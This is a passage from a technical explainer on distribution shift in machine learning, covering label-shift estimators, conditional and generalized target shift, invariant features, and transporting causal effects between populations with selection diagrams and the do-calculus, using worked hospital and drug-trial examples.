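In the hospital example, the estimated frequency of the disease starts at 0.10, moves to 0.19, 0.28, 0.34 and 0.37, and eventually settles at 0.40. The first update gives the covariate-shift answer of 0.19 because it averages the source model's probabilities. Later updates adjust those probabilities, which are based on too low a disease frequency.

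This method assumes the classifier's probabilities are correct for the source domain, so they need to be calibrated. For example, about 70% of the source cases given a 70% probability of belonging to a class should belong to it. Modern neural networks are often overconfident. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) say in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that, with more than two classes, convergence to the true frequencies requires correct probabilities for all classes, not just the most probable one.

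### Recent estimators and comparisons

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere propose an estimator that first counts the predicted classes of the cases where the classifier is most confident. For each remaining case, in order of confidence, it updates the probabilities using the class frequencies counted so far and adds the most likely class to the count. It then updates every case in a final pass. Because the estimator counts only the most likely class, it depends less on the exact probabilities.

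They compared it with the older methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and simulated target shift by changing how many images of each class they drew. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated ratios, in thousandths, under severe shift with 2,500 validation images. The methods in the first column use source images held back from training to adjust the classifier's probabilities.

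| Calibration | Regularized confusion matrix | Expectation-maximization | Incremental update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Simply counting the uncalibrated classifier's predictions gave an error of 50.1. Good calibration matters more here than the choice between expectation-maximization and the new method. Without good calibration, the confusion matrix works best.

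Better frequency estimates did not reliably lead to better classifications. When Zhang, Batista and Kanhere updated the predictions with the estimated ratios, accuracy rose slightly under severe shift and did not change significantly under milder shift. Average recall, which weights every class equally, fell markedly under severe shift. The update favours classes that have become common, which raises the expected number of correct answers at the expense of rare classes. A hospital worried about missing a rare disease would want the corrected probabilities, but should lower the threshold at which it acts on them.

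Moreo, González and del Coz (2026) ran a broader comparison in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, using 42 tabular, text and image datasets with 2 to 100 classes. They also tested density methods, which estimate how the classifier's probabilities are distributed within each class, then find the mixture of classes that best fits the target data. Their new version accounts for the fact that the probabilities add up to one. The table shows each method's average rank among the six, where 1 is best.

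| Method | Average rank by absolute error |
|---|---|
| New density method | 1.9 |
| Earlier density method | 2.2 |
| Expectation-maximization | 2.5 |
| Confusion matrix | 4.1 |
| Counting predicted classes | 4.6 |
| Averaging predicted probabilities | 5.7 |

The new method was significantly better than expectation-maximization (p < 0.05) and the confusion-matrix method (p < 0.001), but not significantly better than the earlier density method. The differences can be small in absolute terms. On photographs of house numbers, the average error per digit was 0.45 percentage points for the new method, 0.53 for expectation-maximization, 0.61 for the confusion-matrix method and 0.98 for counting.

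Uncertainty estimates were less satisfactory. Moreo and colleagues computed sets of intervals that should contain all the true class frequencies in 95% of trials. For the Bayesian version of expectation-maximization, coverage differed from 95% by an average of 25 percentage points. For the two density methods, the gap was 20 to 22 points, and adjustment on validation data reduced it to 13. These trials simulated target shift, and real data could be harder because P(X | Y) may also change.

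Lee and colleagues study how precise an estimate can be. Their estimator of the average outcome in the target domain is the average of a score b(x) over the unlabelled target records, plus a correction for the score's errors on labelled source records, weighted by an estimate of w(y). The score must average y among records with outcome y, which an ordinary prediction need not do. In the hospital example, a positive test would score 9/7 and a negative test −1/7, which average to 1 among the sick and 0 among the well. In the target hospital, the average score is 0.38 × 9/7 − 0.62 × 1/7 = 0.4, the correct frequency.

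They prove that, under their conditions, no estimator in a broad class has a smaller variance than theirs in large samples. In simulations with 500 records, their estimator's mean squared error was 0.0141, compared with 0.0180 for the better of two earlier methods and 0.0132 for a version that used the true ratios. They also used labelled ocean images from 2013 to estimate how many of 329,832 images from 2014 showed plankton. Their 95% interval was 433 images wide, compared with 662 for one of their earlier methods.

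Another of their applications shows why a narrow interval can be misleading. They estimated the average November and December temperature in Szeged, Hungary, from humidity, using the other ten months as source data. The estimates were about 4.1 degrees, with intervals about half a degree wide. But the season might affect humidity directly as well as through temperature. If days at 4 degrees are more humid in November than in March, P(X | Y) is not invariant, and the interval does not include the resulting error.

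### When the features include a cause of the outcome

Target shift excludes features that cause Y, but doctors usually know a patient's age as well as the test result. Suppose that age (A) affects the disease (Y), the disease affects the test result (T), and the domain node points at the disease. Half of the patients in each hospital are over 65. In the source hospital, 40% of patients over 65 and 10% of younger patients are sick. In the target hospital, the rate among patients over 65 has risen to 60%, but nobody there knows this yet.

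P(A | Y) is no longer invariant. In the source hospital, 80% of the sick are over 65, but in the target hospital 86% are. In the graph, the disease is a collider between age and the domain node, so conditioning on it connects them. In the source hospital, 40% of the well are over 65. A researcher who treated age as an effect of the disease would therefore solve 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.5 and get q = 0.25, the same as the source frequency, although the true frequency is now 0.35.

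The solution is to apply the mixture equation within each age group. Once we know both age and disease status, no open path connects the domain node to the test, so P(T | Y, A) is invariant. This remains true if age also affects the test. For each age a,

P*(t | a) = Σ P(t | y, a) · P*(y | a)

If the test is positive for 52% of patients over 65 in the target hospital, then 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.52, so q = 0.6. If it is positive for 17% of younger patients, q = 0.1. The researcher recovers both frequencies without diagnosing any of these patients. A change in the patients' ages would not affect the calculation.

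A single correction for all patients would give wrong individual predictions, even with the right overall frequency. The ratios would be 0.35 / 0.25 = 1.4 for the sick and 0.65 / 0.75 = 0.87 for the well. For younger patients with a positive test, this correction would raise the probability of disease from 0.47 to 0.59, although nothing has changed for them.

Several papers use this approach under different names. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows P(y | z) to change for some features z, while the distribution of the remaining features given y and z stays the same. *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021) estimates the frequency of the outcome separately in each condition, then applies Bayes' rule. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) discusses "sparse joint shift", in which the distribution of the features given the outcome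 and some function of the features stays the same. If that function is constant, this is ordinary target shift. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) gives a formal definition that allows functions of the features, such as an age band, as well as individual features.

Both uniqueness conditions must now hold within every group. If the source hospital has no sick patients under 30, the researcher cannot estimate how the test behaves in them without assuming that it works equally well at all ages. With many causes, or continuous ones, each group may contain too few patients, and the researcher needs a model of how P*(y | a) varies between groups.

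### What unlabelled data can reveal about target shift

Unlabelled target data can sometimes show that the target shift assumption is false. In the first hospital example, the assumption implies that between 10% and 80% of tests are positive, whatever the frequency of the disease. If 90% of tests were positive, the test must have changed, or the patients must differ in some other way.

More informative features allow stricter checks of target shift. Suppose an X-ray can be clear, uncertain or shadowed, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for sick patients and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for healthy ones. If target shift holds and 38% of target X-rays are shadowed, the frequency of disease must be 0.4, and 46% of X-rays should be clear. If only 36% are clear, no frequency of disease fits both figures, so target shift cannot hold.

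Lipton and colleagues describe a general version of this check. The researcher estimates the ratios, reweights the source records, and uses a kernel to compare their features with the target features. If the difference is much larger than sampling error would explain, target shift describes the data poorly.

Passing the check does not confirm target shift, because other changes can produce the same distribution of features. The table shows three explanations for why 38% of tests in the target hospital are positive, and all three fit the unlabelled data perfectly.

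| What changed | Frequency of disease | Probability of disease after a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| Only P(Y): target shift | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Only P(X): covariate shift | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Only the false-alarm rate, from 10% to 33% | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Richer features do not remove this problem. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, considers changes in which the ratio of the target to the source joint distribution is the product of a function of the features x and a function of the outcome y. Any such change amounts to a target shift followed by a covariate shift. Without further constraints, the feature distribution in the target domain does not determine which change occurred. A researcher can choose any frequencies for the outcomes that occur in the source data, then reweight by x to match that feature distribution.

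A detected change in the features is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a change in P(Y). *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) makes that inference only under the assumption that P(X | Y) is fixed. Without that assumption, a change in the classifier's predictions shows that something about the features has changed, but not what. Knowledge of how the data arose can rule out target shift even when no statistical check does. For example, the target shift assumption generally fails if an unmeasured variable that affects both the disease and the symptoms changes between domains, or if hospitals record only patients with certain symptoms.

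Wrongly assuming target shift can make estimates less accurate. Lipton and colleagues call their correction one of the first things to try even when the assumption does not hold. But *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) found that three estimators designed for target shift, including expectation-maximization and a density method, performed worse under covariate shift than averaging the predicted probabilities. Averaging came last in the comparison by Moreo and colleagues, which tested methods under target shift.

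Diagnosing a few patients at the target hospital can help decide between the explanations. If the hospital diagnosed 50 randomly chosen patients who tested positive, it would expect about 42 to be sick under target shift, 24 under covariate shift, and 11 if only the false-alarm rate had risen.

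## Conditional and generalized target shift: when the effects of the outcome also change

A second hospital may have both a higher proportion of sick patients and a different test. Target shift allows only the first change. In a conditional shift, P(X | Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same. In a generalized target shift, both change. In the graph, a domain node pointing at the test result represents a new test, and one pointing at the disease represents a new disease frequency.

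These arrows show that the test's error rates may differ, but not what the new rates are. Let q be the frequency of the disease in the target hospital, d the test's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. If 38% of tests there are positive, then

q · d + (1 − q) · f = 0.38

This is one equation with three unknowns. Even if the hospital knows that q is still 0.1, every detection rate d from 0 to 1 fits the data for some false-alarm rate. The probability of disease after a positive test is 0.1d / 0.38, which can be anything from 0 to 0.26.

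This case is harder than the billing code example because every feature's relation to the disease may have changed. In that example, age and the test kept their relation to the disease, so they still indicated which patients were likely to be sick.

### Two variances and one sum

Zhang and colleagues give an example where the gap can be calculated exactly. The outcome Y is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance a. The single feature is X = Y + noise, where the noise is independent of Y and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance b. Both a and b can differ between domains.

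X is then normal with mean 0 and variance a + b. Mean and variance fully describe a normal distribution, so even unlimited unlabelled target data reveal only the sum a + b. If the sum is 6, then a = 5 with b = 1 gives the same distribution of X as a = 1 with b = 5. The best prediction of Y given X = x is ax / (a + b), so for x = 3 it is 2.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

A prior over the two variances narrows this down. Zhang and colleagues use gamma distributions with scale 1 for both, with shape 3 for a and 1.5 for b. Given the sum a + b, the expected value of a is then two thirds of the sum, and its standard deviation is about one fifth of the sum. The resulting prediction is 2x/3, and its squared error, averaged over the prior, is 22% higher than if we knew a and b. Zhang and colleagues call this "soft" identifiability, meaning that the data do not determine the answer, but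 some answers become much more plausible than others.

With these two priors, the ratio a / (a + b) is independent of the sum a + b. Observing the sum in the unlabelled data therefore narrows the range of a but gives no information about the slope of the prediction, which we know only from the prior.

Zhang and colleagues learn the prior from several source domains, treating all domains as random draws from one "mother" distribution. They tested the approach on images of digits, using a graph in which the digit causes the image. Each test used three labelled collections as source domains and a fourth, unlabelled, as the target. When the target was digits on coloured backgrounds, accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 59.6% for a network trained on the pooled source images. When the target was photographs of house numbers, accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 67.8%. Three domains are very few for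 learning how image styles vary, so much of the gain probably comes from the restrictions built into the neural network, which shares all its parameters across domains except a few that describe each domain.

### Shifting and rescaling each class

A researcher can instead restrict the form of the change. Zhang, Schölkopf, Muandet and Wang did this in the 2013 paper on target shift. They assume that within each class, the target features are distributed like source features that have been shifted and rescaled. For feature j and outcome y,

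new xⱼ = wⱼ(y) · xⱼ + bⱼ(y)

For example, a new X-ray machine might make every image brighter and increase the contrast, with a larger effect on images of diseased lungs. Each class's distribution changes only in its position and its width along each feature.

This restriction is not enough on its own. The example with two variances satisfies it, because a change in b only stretches X around the value of Y, but a and b remain unknown. Theorems 2 and 3 of the 2013 paper give further conditions under which matching P(X) recovers the target distribution. The central one strengthens the linear independence needed for target shift. For each class, we form a weighted sum of two shifted and rescaled versions of its distribution. Whatever weights, shifts and scales we choose, the nonzero sums must be linearly independent.

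The reasoning is the same as for target shift. If one solution has frequencies q(y) and class distributions Q(x | y), and another has q′(y) and Q′(x | y), subtracting one from the other gives

Σ [q(y) · Q(x | y) − q′(y) · Q′(x | y)] = 0 for every x

Each bracket is a weighted sum of the kind described, so by linear independence every bracket must be zero. Summing a bracket over all x gives q(y) = q′(y), and the class distributions must then be equal too. In a conditional shift, the class frequencies are already known, so only the second step is needed.

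The condition fails whenever shifting and rescaling could turn one class into another. Suppose that a measurement follows a bell curve of the same width in each class, centred on 8 for the sick and 5 for the well. In the target domain, the measurements form two such curves, centred on 9 and 6. Both classes may have moved up by 1, or the sick may have moved down to 6 and the well up to 9. In the second case, most diagnoses based on the first explanation would be wrong. The method also penalizes large shifts and rescalings, which favours the first explanation. This preference is sensible, but the unlabelled data cannot show whether the first explanation is correct.

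The algorithm looks for weights, shifts and rescalings that make the source features match the target features, using the same kernel distance as for target shift. It alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the shifts and rescalings fixed, and find the best weight β(y) for each outcome by quadratic programming.
2. Hold the weights fixed, and improve the shifts and rescalings by following the gradient of the distance.

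When the distance stops falling, the researcher trains a model on the transformed and reweighted source records. Unlike the target-shift problem, this minimization is not jointly convex in its unknowns, so the algorithm can stop at a local minimum instead of the global one.

The 2013 paper tested the method on classifying land cover in remote-sensing images. The error fell from 20.73% to 11.96% in one transfer task and from 26.36% to 13.56% in another. Correcting for target shift alone barely helped, so most of the improvement evidently came from allowing for changes in the appearance of the classes. The results do not show that these changes were exactly shifts and rescalings, since an approximate description can also improve predictions.

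### Features that keep their relation to the outcome

Researchers later looked for a transformation T(X) of the features that is easier to transfer than X. For example, if a scanner adds the same unknown amount of brightness to a lesion and the tissue around it, the difference between their brightnesses has an invariant distribution given the disease, but neither brightness alone does.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016) combine this idea with the earlier restriction in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*. They look for components whose distribution given Y is invariant after shifting and rescaling, and estimate the change in P(Y) at the same time. They also point out that methods that only make P(T(X)) similar in the two domains may leave P(Y | T(X)) different.

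If P(T(X) | Y) is invariant without any adjustment, the problem reduces to target shift, with T(X) in place of X. This case is called generalized label shift or conditionally invariant components. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, define such components as features whose distribution given each class is the same in every source domain and the target domain. A constant satisfies this definition but is useless, so they also require the components to help predict the outcome.

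A causal graph can identify some of these components directly. If Y has no causes among the features, any effect of Y qualifies as long as no domain node points to it or to any of its ancestors other than Y. Without a graph, the researcher can look for features that are conditionally invariant across several labelled source domains, then assume that they are also invariant in the target domain. This assumption is more plausible the more the source domains differ, but source data alone cannot prove it.

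Finding the transformation may be unnecessary. Tasche considers the case where T(X) keeps all the information that X contains about Y, in both domains. He proves that generalized label shift is then a change of the kind described earlier, with one factor that depends on y and another, h(x), that depends on x. He also shows that the factor for y is the ratio of the class frequencies, P*(y) / P(y), so h(x) has an average of one within every class.

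In the earlier X-ray example, the image is clear, uncertain or shadowed with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the sick and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the well. A sharper machine multiplies these by 1.15, 0.45 and 1.05, so far fewer images are uncertain. This changes P(X | Y), so target shift no longer holds. But the multiplier h(x) is the same for the sick and the well, so it cancels from Bayes' rule. If 40% of patients are sick, a patient with a shadow has a 0.84 probability of disease with either machine, and expectation-maximization still recovers the 40%.

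*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves that the target distribution is identifiable for changes of this kind if the class distributions are linearly independent, every class occurs in the target domain, and h belongs to a restricted set of functions that leave each class with a proper probability distribution. The result does not cover a machine that improves disease detection without affecting images of healthy lungs, because the factor then depends on y as well as x.

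In *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) allow changes anywhere in the graph. They assume that the observed features are a smooth, invertible function of a smaller number of latent variables, which form a causal graph with Y, and that this function is the same in all domains. In a picture of a horse, one latent variable might describe the head and another the saddle. They first prove that, if the domains vary enough, a model can recover the Markov blanket of Y among the latent variables, up to an invertible transformation.

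That is often not enough for transfer, because a blanket that mixes causes and effects does not show which factor of the distribution to adjust. Ng and colleagues therefore separate the blanket into Y's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects, and show that this separated version is identifiable. The condition for recovering the blanket is demanding, since it requires 2n + m + 1 suitably different domains, where n is the number of latent variables and m is the number of links in a network derived from the graph. With four latent variables and three links, that is 12 domains.

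### When matching aligns the wrong classes

Many popular methods train a neural network to find features that predict Y in the source domain and have the same distribution in both domains. Wu et al. call this domain-invariant projection. These methods can fail because the feature distributions can match even when the classes do not. Johansson et al. (2019) and Zhao et al. (2019) gave simple examples in which such methods do worse than random guessing.

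The following numbers show how this can happen. Half of the patients in the source hospital are sick, and 40% in the target hospital. A test detects 80% of the sick and gives false alarms for 10% of the well in both hospitals. The records also contain a marker that has reversed its meaning:

| | Test, source | Test, target | Marker, source | Marker, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive among the sick | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
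| Positive among the well | 10% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Positive among all patients | 45% | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy as a diagnosis | 85% | 86% | 80% | 26% |

A method that requires equal distributions would reject the test and keep the marker, even though the test's distribution differs only because the disease has become less common. Wu and colleagues call a feature like the marker "label-flipping", meaning its correlation with some class has opposite signs in the two domains. They add that without target labels, there is no practical way to check whether the matching has found the truly invariant features.

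They give three responses, all relying on conditionally invariant components found from several source domains. The simplest is to match distributions within each class across the source domains, estimate the new class frequencies, and reweight the source records to match. In the example, this would keep the test and discard the marker, provided the marker's meaning also varied among the source hospitals.

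Invariant components can also be used to detect a bad model. Suppose the hospital finds, without diagnosing anyone, that the test and the marker disagree for 67% of target patients. The test's known error rates and the estimated frequency of disease imply that the test is wrong for 14%. Whenever two yes-or-no predictions disagree, exactly one is wrong, so the marker must be wrong for at least 67 − 14 = 53% of patients.

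The third reply is to match other features jointly with the invariant components. If the test and the marker are independent given the disease, both are positive for 33% of source patients but only 11% of target patients. Their joint distribution therefore fails to match, even though the marker's distribution matches perfectly. Wu and colleagues prove, for data from certain causal models, that joint matching makes label-flipping less likely. It also addresses the risk that invariant components alone leave out features that would be useful in the target domain.

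All three replies fail if the components assumed to be invariant change in the target domain. If the test's meaning had also reversed, the hospital would be comparing the marker with an equally misleading standard.

### What a few labelled cases add

Labelled target cases give direct evidence about the relation between X and Y. In the example with two variances, prediction depends on only one unknown, the slope a / (a + b). If the true slope is two thirds, a simple regression on eight labelled cases estimates it about as precisely as the gamma priors do, without relying on them.

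With many features, the number of labels needed depends on how many ways the domains can differ. *When few labeled target data suffice* (Ha and Chen, 2025) studies linear models in which Y causes the features. If a method uses only target data, with d features and n labelled records, its error can exceed that of the best linear predictor by an amount of order d / n. With a hundred features, it therefore needs at least about a hundred labelled records.

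For conditional shift, Ha and Chen assume that the source domains differ from one another in r directions, and that the target's difference from them is a mixture of the same directions. For instance, if the source hospitals' machines differ only in brightness and sharpness, the target hospital's machine must differ from them only in those ways. The method first finds the conditionally invariant part of the features from source data, then uses the labelled target records to correct the model in the few remaining directions. The part of the error due to the limited number of target labels falls to order r / n. They prove that no method can improve on this rate without unlabelled target data.

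They tested this on simulated data with 100 features and r = 4, and on a laboratory device with lights, polarizers and sensors, where the task was to infer the setting of a red light. The table gives the squared error, which for the simulation is the excess over the error of the best linear predictor. The small labelled samples had 100 records in the simulation and 40 in the laboratory, plus the same number for tuning.

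| Method | Simulation | Laboratory device |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on one source domain | 17.3 | 0.281 |
| Matching P(X) | 22.7 | 0.181 |
| Conditionally invariant features | 0.84 | 0.079 |
| Invariant features, corrected with few target labels | 0.15 | 0.059 |
| Few target labels alone | over 10,000 | 0.066 |
| Many target labels alone (2,500 and 4,000) | 0.09 | 0.050 |

The huge error in the simulation comes from fitting an ordinary regression with as many features as records, so a regularized regression would have been a fairer baseline. On the laboratory device, 40 target labels alone were nearly enough, and adding the source data improved the results only modestly. Results were similar when Ha and Chen estimated the dry-matter content of one mango cultivar from infrared spectra. The best corrected model had an error of 0.62, compared with 1.21 for regression on one source cultivar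 and 0.65 for regression on 60 labelled target fruits.

The right correction depends on which mechanism has changed. In another simulation, the relation between Y and the features stayed the same, but a hidden disturbance affected both in the target domain. Correcting the conditionally invariant model left an error of 54.6, while correcting the model that matched P(X) reduced it to 0.28. A researcher who does not know which kind of change occurred can fit both and compare them on held-out target labels.

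## Transporting causal effects with selection diagrams

A health department in New York may want to know how many more patients would recover if all of them received a drug, but the only randomized trial took place in Los Angeles. Pearl and Bareinboim designed selection diagrams for questions like this, which are about what a treatment would do rather than who will recover. In their papers, X is the treatment, not a set of features, and Z stands for other variables, such as age.

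### The effect of an intervention

The notation do(x) means setting the treatment X to the value x, regardless of what would normally determine it. This replaces the function for X in the model's equations with the constant x, leaves every other function the same, and removes the arrows into X from the graph. P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of the outcome after this change. A randomized trial estimates it directly because it assigns the treatment at random.

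P(y | x) usually differs from P(y | do(x)). Suppose that 30% of patients in Los Angeles are old. Without the treatment, 30% of patients recover, whatever their age. With it, 50% of the young and 90% of the old recover, so its effect on the probability of recovery is 0.2 for the young and 0.6 for the old. If everyone received it, 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 62% would recover. Suppose also that outside the trial, 60% of old patients seek the treatment but only 20% of young ones do. Then 56% of treated patients are old, and 72.5% of treated patients recover. This is 10.5 points higher than 62% because old patients, who recover more often with the treatment, are also more likely to seek it.

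To transport an effect, the researcher has experiments and ordinary records from the source domain, but only ordinary records from the target domain. The domain nodes again account for every difference between the two, so

P*(v | do(x)) = P(v | do(x), s*)

The effect is transportable if these data determine it uniquely in every model that fits the selection diagram. If two models fit the diagram and all the data but imply different effects, a larger sample would not show which effect is correct. This standard is worst-case because it allows for any variable to change the size of the treatment's effect. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that more effects become transportable if the researcher can rule out some of these interactions.

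Domain nodes can also represent an arrow that exists in only one domain. The diagram includes the arrow and a domain node pointing to the variable at its head, so that variable's mechanism can depend on the cause in one domain but not in the other. If a hidden cause differs between domains, *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) adds a domain node to each variable that the hidden cause directly affects.

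### Three differences between two cities

In each of Pearl and Bareinboim's three main examples, a measured variable Z has a different distribution in New York than in Los Angeles, and the correct calculation depends on why it differs.

Suppose first that Z is age, and that New York's patients are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

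where the sum runs over ages. This is a transport formula: it combines trial results from Los Angeles with the age distribution in New York. Differences in recovery rates average in the same way. If 50% of New York's patients are old, the effect there is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40, compared with 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32 in Los Angeles. Demographers have reweighted figures like this for over a century. The selection diagram adds an explicit reason for doing so, since the absence of a domain node pointing at the outcome means that age-specific effects are invariant.

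Now let Z be language skill, and suppose that nobody recorded age. Skill depends on age but affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. In Los Angeles, say, 80% of old patients and 20% of young ones are fluent in English, so 38% are fluent overall. The trial would find an effect of 0.45 among fluent patients and 0.24 among the rest, purely because fluent patients tend to be older. If more patients are fluent in New York, there are at least two possible explanations:

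| What differs in New York | Share fluent | Los Angeles effect, unadjusted | Reweighted by fluency | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the young are fluent, not 20% | 66% | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 50% of patients are old, not 30% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

If only the relation between age and skill differs, the Los Angeles effect applies to New York without adjustment, and reweighting makes the answer worse. If the ages differ, neither the unadjusted effect nor the reweighted one is right. Because age is unmeasured, we cannot tell which explanation is correct from the distributions of skill, treatment and outcome alone. An outside survey of how skill depends on age could help. If the ages differ, the mixture equation for target shift gives 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.5, so half of New York's patients are old.

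In the third example, Z is a biomarker that the treatment affects, such as cholesterol. Researchers often use a biomarker as a stand-in for an outcome that takes years to observe. Suppose that 80% of treated patients recover if their cholesterol falls and 30% if it does not. Cholesterol falls in 60% of treated patients in Los Angeles, so 60% recover. In New York, it falls in only 40% of them. The transport formula is now

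P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z | x)

which gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50%. The weights have to come from treated patients. If cholesterol falls in 25% of all New York patients, treated or not, using that share would give 42.5%.

This formula assumes that the cities differ only in how cholesterol responds to the drug, and that the drug and cholesterol have no hidden common cause. If people who take the drug also eat better, P*(z | x) combines the effects of drug and diet. A second, shorter trial in New York could then measure the drug's effect on cholesterol without waiting to see who recovers.

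### Deriving a transport formula

The do-calculus, which Pearl introduced in 1995, consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Each rule applies if Z and Y are d-separated given X and W in the graph with certain arrows removed.

1. Ignore an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w). Delete the arrows into X before checking d-separation.
2. Replace an action with an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w). Delete the arrows into X and out of Z.
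3. Ignore an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w). Delete the arrows into X, and the arrows into any member of Z that does not then cause a member of W, directly or indirectly.

In rule 2, for example, deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only the paths that could make Z and Y dependent without Z affecting Y. If all of those paths are blocked, setting Z to a value and observing that value give the same distribution for Y.

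Pearl and Bareinboim (Theorem 1) show that the effect P(y | do(x), s*) is transportable if these rules can rewrite it so that no term contains both s* and a do-expression. Terms with s* but no do-expression come from observations in the target domain, and terms with a do-expression but no s* come from experiments in the source domain. Bareinboim and Pearl later proved that this condition is also necessary.

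The theorem does not specify which rules to apply or in what order, but Theorem 2 gives a simpler test. A set of variables is S-admissible if, together with the treatment, it d-separates the outcome from the domain nodes after the arrows into the treatment are removed. The treatment's effect within each group defined by those variables is then the same across domains.

Age passes this test when the domain node points at age, because conditioning on age blocks the path domain → age → outcome. When the domain node points at language skill, the path is domain → skill ← age → outcome. Skill is a collider on this path, so conditioning on skill opens it, which is why reweighting by skill gave the wrong answer.

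The age formula now follows in five steps:

1. P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*), because the domain nodes account for all differences.
2. = Σ P(y | do(x), z, s*) · P(z | do(x), s*), by splitting the probability according to age.
3. = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | do(x), s*), by rule 1, because age is S-admissible.
4. = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | s*), by rule 3, because the treatment does not change anyone's age.
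5. = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z), because P(z | s*) is the age distribution in New York.

The same argument works for any S-admissible set of variables that the treatment does not affect.

Two special cases do not require combining data in this way. An effect is directly transportable if it is the same in both domains. This happens when the only domain node points at the treatment, for example because doctors in New York prescribe the drug more often. Randomization removes the influence of prescribing habits on the trial's result. An effect is trivially transportable if it can be computed from observations in the target domain alone. If the graph is X → Y ← domain, with no hidden common causes, the effect in New York may differ from the one measured in the Los Angeles trial, but P*(y | do(x)) equals P*(y | x).

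Step 4 fails for a biomarker, because the treatment changes it. Theorem 3 deals with this by breaking the effect into smaller effects. The effect of X on Y is transportable if at least one of these conditions holds:

- it is trivially transportable;
- some set Z is S-admissible, and the effect of X on Z is transportable;
- some set W d-separates X from Y, and the effect of X on W is transportable.

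In the cholesterol example, cholesterol is S-admissible. The drug's effect on cholesterol is trivially transportable, since P*(z | do(x)) = P*(z | x) when the drug and cholesterol have no hidden common cause. The second condition therefore gives the biomarker formula.

The conditions can be applied repeatedly, as the variables get closer to the treatment. Suppose that a drug blocks an enzyme (W), the enzyme affects cholesterol (Z), and cholesterol affects heart disease (Y). The cities differ only in how cholesterol depends on the enzyme. Then

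P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · Σ P(w | do(x)) · P*(z | w)

where the outer sum runs over cholesterol levels and the inner one over enzyme levels. New York only has to measure enzyme and cholesterol levels, even in people who have never taken the drug. The trial does not have to estimate how the enzyme, cholesterol and heart disease vary jointly, which would need more data. Theorem 3 misses some transportable effects, but it is easier to use than the algorithms that find them all.

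### When transport is worth the trouble

Without hidden common causes, the effect of an intervention follows from the factorization into mechanisms. Setting X to x removes the mechanism of X and leaves the others alone:

P*(v | do(x)) = ∏ P*(vᵢ | direct causes of vᵢ)

The product runs over every variable except X, and X equals x wherever it appears among the causes. This is called the truncated factorization. It contains only ordinary conditional distributions. If New York records every variable in the graph, it can estimate all of them from its own patients. As Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, point out, every effect is then already identifiable in the target domain. In the age example,

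P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P*(y | x, z) · P*(z)

Los Angeles no longer appears in the formula. If there are no hidden common causes, then in principle no trial is needed elsewhere, provided that New York has complete records of treated and untreated patients at every age.

That condition often fails. If the drug is new, New York has no treated patients, so we cannot estimate P*(y | x, z) for the treatment from its data. The New York data may also include patients' ages but not whether they recovered. In both cases, the Los Angeles trial can supply the missing part.

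Transport also helps when target samples are small. Suppose New York has 1,000 patient records, half of them from old patients, and the Los Angeles trial has 10,000 participants, 30% of them old. In both, half of each age group received the treatment. With the recovery rates above, estimating the effect from New York's records alone gives a standard error of about 0.028. Combining the trial results with the ages of the 1,000 New Yorkers reduces it to about 0.011. The gain in precision can be larger with more variables, and Pearl and Bareinboim note that it extends to predictions.

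The smaller error depends on age-specific effects being the same in both cities. Estimating the effect from New York's records instead means assuming that treatment and recovery have no hidden common cause there. If the two estimates differ by much more than sampling error, at least one of these assumptions is probably wrong, but the comparison does not show which.

If New York has no data, P*(z) is unknown and the age formula can't be evaluated, although the effect must still lie between 0.2 and 0.6. Felekis and colleagues calculate intervals for such cases, using linear models and a limit on how far the target domain may differ from the source. They learn one transformation of the source model that performs well under the worst permitted difference, then use its remaining error to bound the effects.

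They tested this on ecological data from Portland, with four interventions on canopy. The actual difference between the source and target watersheds was 1.165 on their scale. With a limit of 2, the narrower of their two types of interval contained all four true effects. The limit that best fitted the target observations was 0.2, and with that limit these intervals contained none of the true effects. A useful interval therefore requires a reasonable judgement of how different the target domain could be.

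### Combining several sources

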